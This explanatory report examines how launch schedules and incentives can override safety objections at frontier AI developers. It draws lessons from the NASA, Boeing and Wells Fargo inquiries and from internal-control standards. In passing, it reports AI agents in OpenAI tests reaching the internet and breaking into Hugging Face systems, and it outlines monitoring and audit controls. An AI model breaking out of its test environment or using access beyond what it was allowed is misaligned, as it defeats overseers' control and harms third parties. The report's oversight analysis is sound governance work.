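The argument uses the same logic as the race models, in which a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. An agreement that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Outside evaluators could help by giving each company some assurance that the others were complying.

During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused for days or weeks without waiting for an agreement, so competition does not prevent a short pause. But both kept their products on sale, and Axios observed that neither was stopping altogether. No frontier developer has tested whether it could survive a year-long pause while its rivals continued.

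Zuckerberg objects that companies can manage their own releases, as he believes Meta did with Muse. That works for risks that show up in a company's own tests, but it doesn't protect against a rival with lower standards. Others object on political grounds. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Without government support, an agreement would be hard to enforce.

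Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to delay new products may look like a cartel. Anthropic acknowledged this indirectly by asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Coordination could also protect today's leaders from newcomers, especially if a newcomer had to slow down before it had caught up. A company can also support a collective slowdown in public and use the lack of an agreement as an excuse to delay nothing itself. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators without waiting for others partly answers this criticism, but it concerns oversight and does not slow anything down.

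### Why stopped launches are easier to see

A company that stops a launch has good reasons to announce it, because the announcement explains the delay to customers and makes the company look responsible. When leaders overrule a safety objection, they have no reason to publicise it, and the people who objected may fear losing their jobs if they do. Counting public cases therefore exaggerates how often safety objections succeed.

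Counting only public cases could greatly overstate how often leaders accept safety objections. Suppose safety staff raise ten serious objections in a year. Leaders accept three and announce all three. They overrule the other seven, and the press reports only one of those. The public then sees four objections, three of them accepted, so the acceptance rate appears to be 75% when it is actually 30%. Neither figure includes problems that staff noticed but never raised.

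Some successful objections also go unreported at first. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze became widely known only at the end of August, when the company was explaining its incidents and wanted to show that it had taken precautions. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and disclosed the October restart three weeks late. Developers may have stopped other runs without disclosing it, so the public record could be missing some cases in which safety objections succeeded.

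Decisions to continue despite safety concerns usually become public only if harm follows. The advice of 27 June not to stop OpenAI's test is public because the same kind of test led to the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would probably never have learned of the advice. To measure how often companies put safety findings ahead of a schedule, researchers would need a record of every serious objection, what the company did about it and how long that took.

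The terms of an outside investigation limit how useful it can be. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its judgement calls, but it stood by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

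## Accident and misconduct inquiries in other industries

Investigators of failures in spaceflight, aviation and banking have often had access that outsiders lack at AI companies. Four major inquiries examined the loss of two space shuttles, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a sales scandal at Wells Fargo. NASA, Boeing and Wells Fargo all had demanding targets, and in all four cases staff raised concerns before the failure became public.

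### Challenger and the flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident to investigate, with former secretary of state William Rogers as chair.

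NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, which required frequent launches. In 1985 it flew nine missions and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. A later National Academies assessment estimated that the three remaining shuttles could sustain only 8 to 10 flights a year.

NASA had not provided enough staff or equipment for its schedule. Many contract employees at Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or longer, and fatigue was a major factor in a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned lift-off on 6 January 1986. Budget cuts delayed purchases of spare parts, so 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed came from other shuttles. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that, without the accident, somebody would soon have had to postpone a launch because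 its crew was not trained.

The schedule also left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held its top-level readiness review about two weeks before a launch. Challenger's review took place on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, an inspection of that shuttle's boosters found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. At 24 flights a year, launches would have been about 15 days apart, so each review would have come just after the previous launch. A frontier developer that releases models in quick succession could have the same problem if it reviews a new model before it understands how the last one behaved in use.

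On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They had no data for temperatures that low, and the company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged this advice in a teleconference. During a private break in the call, a senior Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own management. Thiokol then recommended the launch.

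Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, recalled that NASA accepted the new advice without any probing discussion. The Online Ethics Center points out that NASA made the engineers prove that flying was dangerous, whereas Boisjoly was used to people having to show that it was safe. A release review could shift the burden of proof in the same way by asking testers to prove that a model is dangerous.

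Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management. The officials who approved the launch therefore did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Documents and sworn testimony from those involved provide strong evidence of this failure of communication. There is weaker evidence that the flight rate caused the decision. All the key participants swore that nobody outside had pressed them to launch, and the Commission found no sign that anyone had. That is good evidence against interference by the White House, which the press had suspected, but it doesn't exclude pressure from NASA's own schedule. The Commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally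 have obscured engineering concerns". It concluded more firmly that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

NASA's plan to launch two space probes in May 1986 is a clearer case of a schedule affecting safety standards. The probes were to use Centaur, a booster with highly volatile fuel, and missing the launch window would have meant waiting a year. NASA had granted several safety waivers and, in the rush, left safety improvements off the first two boosters. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add these and other improvements. The mission never flew, and nobody knows whether the final safety review would have stopped it.

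The Commission described a "relentless pressure" to fly more often and told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. It also asked for strict limits on late changes to a shuttle's cargo, because each change created more work for people who were already behind.

### Vaughan's rival reading

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers and their engineers had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

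The designers of the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had expected no damage to the O-rings. When hot gas first eroded one, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal had a margin of safety and approved further flights. They then treated each safe return as evidence that the joint could tolerate damage, which made slightly worse damage easier to accept. People could follow the rules at every step and still end up far from the original standard of no damage.

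Much of the Commission's own evidence fits this account. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it made the problem a formal bar to launching, but Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, regularly waived it, including six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Testimony and letters from the time show that managers at his level believed they had an ample safety margin. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in conditions for which he had data. In its history of the joint, the Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

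Vaughan's theory explains the waivers better than it explains the decision made on the eve of the launch. The forecast temperature was outside the engineers' experience and they objected in writing, so this danger had not become normal to them. Vaughan argued that the managers applied NASA's usual standard of proof and the engineers' argument fell short of it. But Thiokol changed its recommendation without new test data, and its managers had a large contract to consider.

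Production pressure is still important in Vaughan's account. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that she saw it as part of the agency's culture, along with a businesslike concern for efficiency and obedience to rules and hierarchy. Over several years, such pressure can make it convenient to classify a fault as "acceptable", without anyone ordering a shortcut.

If managers cut corners knowingly, removing launch bonuses or allowing more time can help. Those changes do much less when everyone believes that a fault is harmless. Somebody then has to compare the current standard with the original one and ask why it changed. Standards may have begun to drift in this way at OpenAI in 2026, when staff saw agents reaching the internet during tests and let the tests continue, although a few weeks is a short time for such a drift.

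### Columbia and the space-station deadline

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* describes an inquiry of nearly seven months, with more than 200 formal interviews and 30,000 documents.

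At the time, NASA was building the International Space Station and had to convince the White House and Congress that it could control costs and meet schedules. If it failed, they might halt construction at a much smaller station than NASA wanted. Its test was to launch a section called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this date an "artificial requirement". According to a passage of the Board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), managers brushed aside any suggestion that meeting it would be difficult.

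In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a space shuttle's booster area during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Node 2 deadline encouraged managers to keep flying after this strike. They had come to see foam as a maintenance problem between flights, not a danger to the crew. When foam hit another shuttle, Columbia, three months later, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board concluded that managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle, together with the need to stay on schedule, outweighed the engineers' concerns.

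These two causes are difficult to separate. Foam had hit shuttles for two decades without destroying one, so managers might have thought it harmless even without a deadline. The deadline better explains the decision to keep flying after October, since a long investigation would have threatened the launch of Node 2. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight (2003)* reports that the Board also blamed politics, budgets and complacency. The Board's findings fit Vaughan's theory but do not independently support it, because she largely wrote the report's eighth chapter.

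Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Managers may sincerely fail to notice the pressure they put on others. The same could be true of AI executives who deny that a launch date affected testing, so investigators should also ask the testers.

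Three years after the accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described NASA as hurrying again, this time to finish the station by 2010. NASA had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it finished testing whether the tank was safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

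Boeing developed the MAX under intense pressure to compete with a new Airbus plane. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, had clocks installed in a conference room to count down to milestones such as the first flight. He told the Committee's staff that the clocks were meant to generate excitement, but acknowledged that there was also "a schedule that needed to be met". After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing rewarded the chief engineer, Michael Teal, with restricted stock options.

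Another target probably did more to shape the design. Boeing wanted to let airlines move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Its managers therefore avoided changes that might lead the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require such training, even when the changes could have made the plane safer. They rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed that was already standard on another Boeing plane, partly because of its cost. In 2012, a company test pilot found that reacting slowly to an unwanted activation of MCAS could be catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, airlines or pilots, because it believed the rules did not require it to. The staff who developed the training without simulators later received a company award.

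Some of the people who reviewed the plane for the FAA were Boeing employees. The agency lets manufacturers appoint employees as authorised representatives, who check designs on its behalf. Boeing surveyed more than 520 members of this programme in November 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of also serving as Boeing's technical experts.

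When the Committee asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. But a company can put its reviewers under pressure even when they know how to report it.

AirInsight quotes the Committee's finding that some representatives failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Pressure therefore affected the review at both the company and the regulator.

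The Committee's evidence is strongest on the training target, because internal documents connect it to design choices. The survey is good evidence that reviewers felt pressure, but the published results don't connect that pressure to a decision about MCAS. In some of the most alarming messages in the report, employees said they would not put their families on a MAX. These messages were about faulty simulators in 2018, a year after the FAA certified the plane, so they cannot explain its approval.

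Factory workers were under pressure too. Ed Pierson, a manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned in June 2018 that tired workers and the pace of production were endangering quality, and he later urged Boeing to halt the line. At its peak the plant made 52 planes a month, with an estimated profit of $12 million to $15 million on each, so a month's halt at that rate would have delayed $624 million to $780 million in profit. Boeing did not slow production until after the second crash. However, the Committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash.

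Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The FAA welcomed the House Committee's scrutiny but said its certification process had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The Committee thought two crashes of a compliant plane within five months showed that the rules themselves were inadequate.

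The FAA had also begun to investigate the pressure on representatives. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the agency sent Boeing two letters about it in June 2019 and March 2020. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with the representatives' work and allows civil penalties for those who do. Under the law, interference includes harassment, threats and other duties that conflict with a representative's role. The law can therefore protect a reviewer's judgement before an accident, whereas a whistleblower law mainly protects people after they report something.

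### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's sales targets led to fraud. Employees sold customers products they didn't need and sometimes opened accounts without their permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Its independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

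The leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, expected the number of products sold to grow substantially every year. Regional managers objected that the goals were unrealistic and led to accounts nobody used. The leaders kept the goals, partly because they feared that stricter quality rules would also reduce good sales. In Los Angeles and Arizona, some senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a goal, and some did lose them.

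Wells Fargo employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than they blamed bonuses, though the bonuses also rewarded sales too heavily. The experiment with loan officers isolated the effect of a bonus, but employees at Wells Fargo also had to worry about dismissal and public criticism. Abolishing a launch bonus may therefore change little if employees still fear the consequences of a delay.

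Wells Fargo's central risk, legal and audit departments, which should have acted as a check, tended to defer to the divisions. They treated cases of misconduct one by one and missed the pattern. Community Bank head Carrie Tolstedt and the division's own risk officer kept the board from learning how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. The directors learned that the number was about 5,300 only from the 2016 settlements. Bad news from a safety team that reports to the head of a product division could likewise fail to reach the board.

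The investigators also compared goals with results over time. They looked at what share of new accounts received more than a token first deposit, since customers are unlikely to put money into an account they didn't want. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as the goals became harder to reach, so the share of practically empty accounts doubled. The share of funded accounts recovered after the goals began to grow more slowly in 2013, and it passed 95% by 2016. Allegations of misconduct and the resulting departures rose, peaked in late 2013 and then fell.

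This is the best causal evidence in the four inquiries, because the problem grew as the target became harder and shrank as the pressure eased. However, a newspaper exposed the practices in Los Angeles in 2013 and the bank began to police sales more closely, so easier goals may not account for the whole improvement.

The investigation was less independent than a public inquiry. A California State Assembly document lists the chair of the board's risk committee among the four directors who oversaw the investigation. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, wrote that the report failed miserably to find the scandal's root causes, and Canadian HR Reporter made a similar criticism in *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. These objections cast more doubt on the report's findings about the board than on those about the branches, which the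 deposit data support.

The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million of executives' pay. Tolstedt lost unvested shares worth $19 million and options worth about $47.3 million. In April 2017, the board also recovered $28 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, on top of earlier penalties, according to Wells Fargo (2017). These penalties came years after the misconduct began, so they show that a company can recover pay but not that the threat of losing it would have prevented the fraud.

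The bank also abolished product sales goals in its branches and based its new bonuses on customer service. When the board dismissed four more senior officers of the Community Bank in February 2017, it was more lenient with leaders who had challenged the goals. Such leniency gives managers a reason to object to a bad target even if they cannot change it.

### Differences from AI development

The investigators could often compare a decision with a known standard. NASA had a written list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and a bank can ask customers whether they wanted an account. Safety testers at frontier developers have fewer such standards and sometimes have to set their own, as OpenAI did for one biology test of GPT-6 Astra. After a harmful release, an inquiry might struggle to show that reviewers had departed from accepted practice. Investigators would also find it harder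 to detect a gradual drift in standards if the developer had changed its tests with every model.

A developer can also correct a model after launch, whereas NASA could do little for Challenger once its boosters had ignited. This is a reasonable argument for accepting more uncertainty before a release. It is much weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for harms that happen faster than a company can respond.

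Airlines could not carry passengers on the MAX until the FAA certified it, whereas OpenAI's own leadership decides whether to release a model. In this respect a frontier developer is more like NASA, which approved its own launches. The MAX inquiry is also a reason not to expect too much from certification, since pressure affected both the FAA's managers and the Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could face similar pressure if they come to depend on the companies' goodwill.

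Investigators' powers also varied. The Rogers Commission questioned officials under oath, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Wells Fargo's investigators could not make Tolstedt talk, and she declined on her lawyers' advice. METR had even less freedom when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI set the terms.

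## What internal-control standards say about excessive pressure

The inquiries into NASA, Boeing and Wells Fargo examined pressure on staff after something had gone wrong. Managers and auditors can use internal-control standards to look for it beforehand. Under the two main American standards, managers should adjust excessive pressure, but neither standard defines how much is excessive or requires a frontier developer to look for it in safety testing.

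### Who issues the standards and whom they bind

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. It published the current version of its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 2013. The framework is voluntary, but most companies listed in the United States use it because securities law requires them to assess their financial controls against a recognised standard.

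The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, adapted COSO's principles for public bodies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. A 1982 law requires federal executive agencies to follow it, and the 2025 revision applies from fiscal year 2026. Other organisations may choose to adopt it.

Both frameworks have the same structure. An organisation sets objectives for its operations, reporting and compliance with the law. Five components of internal control help it meet them: the control environment (the organisation's values, structure and oversight), risk assessment, control activities (the specific checks that reduce a risk), information and communication, and monitoring. These components contain 17 principles in total. Pressure on staff comes under principle 5, on accountability, which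 is part of the control environment.

Managers assess the principles first, then the components, then the whole system. If one principle is ineffective, its component and the whole system are ineffective too, however well the other parts work. An organisation with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of the 17 principles would have only a 42% chance of satisfying them all. In practice, failures probably occur together, so the true chance would be higher.

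Managers have more room for judgement in deciding whether a principle has failed. Under the Green Book, they consider how badly a deficiency could affect an objective, how likely that is, and the kind of deficiency, such as whether it may involve fraud. An organisation can therefore have several deficiencies and still satisfy the principle.

The Green Book's 17 principles are requirements, but its paragraphs on incentives and pressure are guidance on how to apply principle 5, which requires agencies to hold people accountable for their control responsibilities. Ignoring one of these paragraphs is not in itself a violation. An auditor who finds overworked staff has to argue that the agency failed to meet principle 5, and can cite the guidance as support.

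### COSO's accountability principle

Under principle 5, an organisation "holds individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities in the pursuit of objectives". COSO breaks this into five points of focus for managers and the board:

- They tell people what their control responsibilities are, hold them to these and correct problems.
- They choose performance measures and rewards that suit each level of the organisation, reflect conduct as well as results, and take account of longer-term objectives.
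- They keep rewards in line with people's control responsibilities.
- They evaluate and adjust pressure when they assign work, choose performance measures and judge performance.
- They reward or discipline people according to how well they have carried out their control responsibilities.

The point about pressure covers more than pay. A manager can create excessive pressure by giving a tester too much work, even if nobody earns a bonus for launching. The point also applies to the board, which at a frontier developer may hear about a launch date but not how much testing has to be done before then.

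For these checks, COSO suggests that a board look at past errors and violations and ask whether its performance measures might have pushed people to override controls. It also suggests hiring outsiders to interview employees. Employees may report pressure that their managers don't notice, as at NASA before the loss of Columbia.

A frontier developer could copy some practices from COSO's invented companies. Timber Co. bases 30% of each manager's potential bonus on whether the manager demonstrates the company's core values, which it judges using comments from employees. At Modern Financial Services, a department's audit grade can affect its pay. The department gets credit in the grade for reporting its own control weaknesses and loses marks for those that the auditors find first.

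An AI developer could do the same for teams that tell the release review which tests they haven't finished. In Austin's model of software deadlines, admitting a delay carries a career penalty, and credit for honesty would offset some of it. The scheme would need an auditor who could find what a team had left out. Otherwise, a team could report a few trivial gaps and omit a serious one.

COSO wrote these examples to show how companies can make their financial reports reliable. Its framework also covers operations and legal compliance, so a developer could use it for safety testing. But the developer would first have to make safe release one of its objectives, because internal control only helps an organisation achieve the objectives it has set. If a company's sole objective were to launch on time, a control system that rushed the testers might be working as intended. GAO lists unsuitable objectives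 among the problems that even good controls can't overcome, and tells managers to check that their objectives are consistent with the law and other external requirements.

### COSO's example of a sales bonus

COSO also published an illustration in which an invented company assesses its control environment. The bonuses of its senior managers and division leaders depend directly on sales and make up a large part of their pay. There is no evidence that anyone has considered the resulting pressure or any controls to limit it. Management classifies this as a major deficiency and concludes that principle 5 is not working.

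Principle 1, on integrity and ethical values, fails too. The company doesn't train staff in its standards of conduct or assess whether they follow them, and it deals with violations case by case. Because two principles fail, management concludes that the control environment is not working. It would therefore have to conclude that the whole system of internal control is ineffective. The bonuses alone would have led to the same conclusion, because a component is ineffective if any one of its principles fails.

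The illustration mentions no employee who lied about sales or sold a customer something they didn't need, so management can find a major deficiency in a pay scheme before it does any harm. An internal-control assessor only has to show that the organisation has left a serious risk unmanaged, whereas investigators in the inquiries into past accidents had to show that pressure influenced a particular decision.

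COSO doesn't treat every large sales bonus as a failure, however. The company's mistake was failing to consider or limit the pressure. Management judged two other problems less serious. The board had not documented some of its reviews, but other controls may have compensated for that, and its oversight had not kept up with changes in the business, but those changes affected only a small part of the company. A developer could similarly defend a launch bonus by pointing to a working safeguard, such as a release committee that can postpone the launch.

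### The Green Book on incentives and pressure

In paragraph 5.04 of the Green Book, GAO warns that incentives can have unintended consequences and tells managers to check that any incentives they offer fit the organisation's standards of conduct. Managers do not have to offer incentives.

In paragraph 5.07, GAO tells managers to adjust excessive pressure. It writes that pressure can come from goals or from regular peaks in work, such as preparing year-end accounts, and that too much can lead to people "cutting corners". A frontier developer may have a similar peak before each launch, when training has finished and several groups of testers need the final model at once. Managers can predict this peak, so they can plan extra staff for it.

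In paragraph 5.08, GAO makes management responsible for evaluating the pressure and gives two examples of remedies, rebalancing workloads and adding resources. Both reduce the work per person, but they would not have removed the fear of dismissal at Wells Fargo. To remove it, managers would also have needed to lower the sales goals or change what happened to people who missed them.

Pressure appears again in paragraph 8.10, as one of three risk factors for fraud. People may have an incentive or be under pressure to commit fraud, have an opportunity because controls are weak, and be able to justify it to themselves. GAO adds that these factors are often present when fraud occurs but don't prove that it has.

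GAO's definition of fraud covers deliberate misstatements in non-financial reports, which could include reports of safety tests. A tester who reported completing a test she never ran would come close to meeting this definition. Under the Green Book, fraud must also involve obtaining something of value, which could be a bonus. A tester who rushed through every test and missed a problem would not be committing fraud, though excessive pressure might have caused both cases. Checks designed to catch deliberate misstatements therefore won't catch most of the damage that haste can do.

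GAO also tells managers to consider the risk that they will override controls themselves. An AI company executive who launched a model without a required release review would be overriding a control. An executive who held the review but rejected the safety team's advice might not be, because the company's rules may allow this, as OpenAI's do.

### Deciding what counts as excessive

Neither COSO nor GAO says how many hours, what staffing ratio or how large a bonus makes pressure excessive. A universal threshold would probably be a poor guide, because tasks and people differ, and experiments on software testing suggest that moderate time pressure can make simple work more efficient. But without any threshold, managers who want to keep a launch date can decide that the pressure is acceptable.

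A company can choose its own measure in advance. The Green Book requires organisations to define objectives and the acceptable variation in meeting them. In one of GAO's examples, an agency aims to process benefit applications in 10 business days and accepts anything from 8 to 12. A frontier developer might require that testers get at least 80% of their planned time, and that a board committee approve any launch that gives them less.

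Such a rule could encourage managers to press for shorter plans, which would make the ratio look better without giving anyone more time. Testers might also ask for more time than they need. The company could limit both problems by comparing each plan with how long the same tests took on earlier models. It could also count refused requests for more time, track overtime, and survey testers about pressure, as Boeing did with the employees who checked its planes for the regulator.

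The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their internal control every year, but only over financial reporting. A launch bonus could come up in this assessment if it might tempt someone to record revenue too early, but not because it might lead a tester to skip a test of an AI model's dangerous biological knowledge. A separate rule covers how companies collect important information for their public filings, but it concerns what investors learn and does not require adequate testing.

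Newly listed companies also get extra time to comply. Anthropic, which priced its initial public offering in November 2026, doesn't have to include the assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report. OpenAI is still private, so the requirement doesn't apply to it.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a frontier developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. Its safety framework promises that staff will complete a set of tests before every launch, so safe release is one of its objectives. The head of product will get a $500,000 bonus if the model launches on that day and no bonus if it is late. She also decides how long testing lasts. Four testers receive the final model on 18 May. Their test plan would take them five weeks (20 person-weeks of work), but they have only two (eight person-weeks).

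#### Evidence

An assessor would collect the bonus agreement, the test plan, the testers' requests for more time and the minutes of the board's pay committee. She would interview the testers without their managers present and check the test logs to see which tests they had finished. She would also need to know whether five weeks was a reasonable estimate.

Suppose the same tests took four and a half to five and a half weeks on the last three models. The testers asked for three more weeks, and the head of product refused. The pay committee discussed the size of her bonus, but not how it might affect testing.

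The company might reply that new automated tools had made the old estimate obsolete. The assessor can check this by comparing the testing completed by 1 June with the plan. If the testers had finished the whole plan to the usual standard, the estimate was wrong and the pressure may not have been excessive. If they had dropped tests or replaced long ones with short ones, the company's explanation would be much less convincing.

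#### Finding

Auditors often present a finding as the rule, what happened, why it happened and what harm could follow. Here, the rule is principle 5, which requires managers and the board to evaluate and adjust pressure. The testers had 40% of the working time they needed, and a large bonus depended on not giving them more. This happened because the person who controlled the testing time would lose money by extending it. As a result, the company could release a model with a dangerous ability that its testers had not had time to find.

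This is a flaw in the design of the controls, because the tests would be incomplete even if everyone followed the company's procedures. The assessor would therefore not need to prove that any tester had cut corners. The harm could be severe, and with more than half the planned work missing, testers would be fairly likely to miss a problem. She would therefore probably call the flaw a major deficiency, conclude that principle 5 had failed, and report that the company's whole system of internal control was ineffective.

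The shortage of time might be only an ordinary deficiency if a committee whose members gained nothing from the launch date had the power to postpone it, and had done so before. A complaints hotline would be a weaker defence, as Boeing's survey of its reviewers showed.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to launch three weeks later. The company could also follow GAO's examples and move people from other work. Six testers would need about three and a third weeks, and ten could finish in two if the newcomers worked as fast as the original team and the tasks divided perfectly. If one test was an outside study that took three weeks regardless of staffing, the company could not meet the original date by adding people.

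The testers could start earlier on an unfinished version of the model, though they might miss problems that appear later in training. Alternatively, they could drop the least important tests and tell the release reviewers which ones were missing. Dropping tests would reduce the pressure by accepting more risk, so someone without a launch bonus should make that choice.

The company would also need to change the bonus, or the same thing could happen at the next launch. If the payment fell by 1% for each day of delay, a three-week delay would cost the head of product $105,000 instead of the full $500,000 under the existing terms. The company could also pay the bonus only after the release review confirmed that the tests were complete. Giving someone else control of the testing schedule would help regardless of the bonus terms.

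None of these changes would help with a model already on the market. The company would first have to run the missing tests and be prepared to restrict or withdraw the model if the results were bad.

### Pay rules for control functions

Financial regulators have gone further than COSO on pay. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published principles for pay at large financial firms. One principle requires that staff in risk and financial control be independent, have enough authority, and receive pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. Their pay must also reflect the importance of their role, so a bank can't satisfy the principle by hiring low-paid, inexperienced risk officers.

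Under this rule, a risk officer who checks a trading desk should not earn more because the desk makes more money. In the worked example, the rule would forbid paying the testers for launching on 1 June or letting the head of product decide their bonuses. COSO would allow such arrangements if the company had considered the pressure and limited it. The Forum's rule removes that source of pressure, which makes compliance easier to check.

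Equity is harder to deal with. If one of a bank's ten equally profitable divisions increases its profit by 10%, the bank's total profit rises by only 1%, so a risk officer who owns shares in the bank gains little by being lenient with that division. A frontier developer, however, may earn most of its revenue from one family of models. A tester who owns shares in the developer then has a stake in the product she is testing, and her pay becomes less independent as the company depends more on that product.

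A developer could pay its safety staff in cash instead of shares. But employees' shares at these companies have risen so much in value that safety staff might end up with far less than colleagues in product teams, and good testers might leave. The Forum's two aims, independent pay and pay that reflects the importance of the role, would then conflict. A company could reduce this conflict by offering a large fixed sum that vests over several years, though this would be expensive.

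The Forum's principle would not have given the testers in the worked example more time, and even well-paid, fully independent testers can't do five weeks of work in two weeks.

### The risk-culture measure in the EU code

The nearest equivalent for frontier developers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet certain duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which can pose what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms.

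In one measure, signatories of the code promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture, according to the code, is that the staff who assess and reduce systemic risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage them from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments. Other signs include that staff can challenge decisions and that anonymous surveys show they feel comfortable raising concerns.

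A separate measure requires a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for these risks have suitable resources, including staff, money and computing power. The code thus addresses both the bonus and the shortage of testers in the worked example, and does so specifically for AI safety. It is weaker than the banking principle on pay because the code treats good incentives as only one possible sign of a healthy culture, so a company could point to its staff surveys instead and leave a launch bonus in place.

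OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk-culture measure. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

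The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

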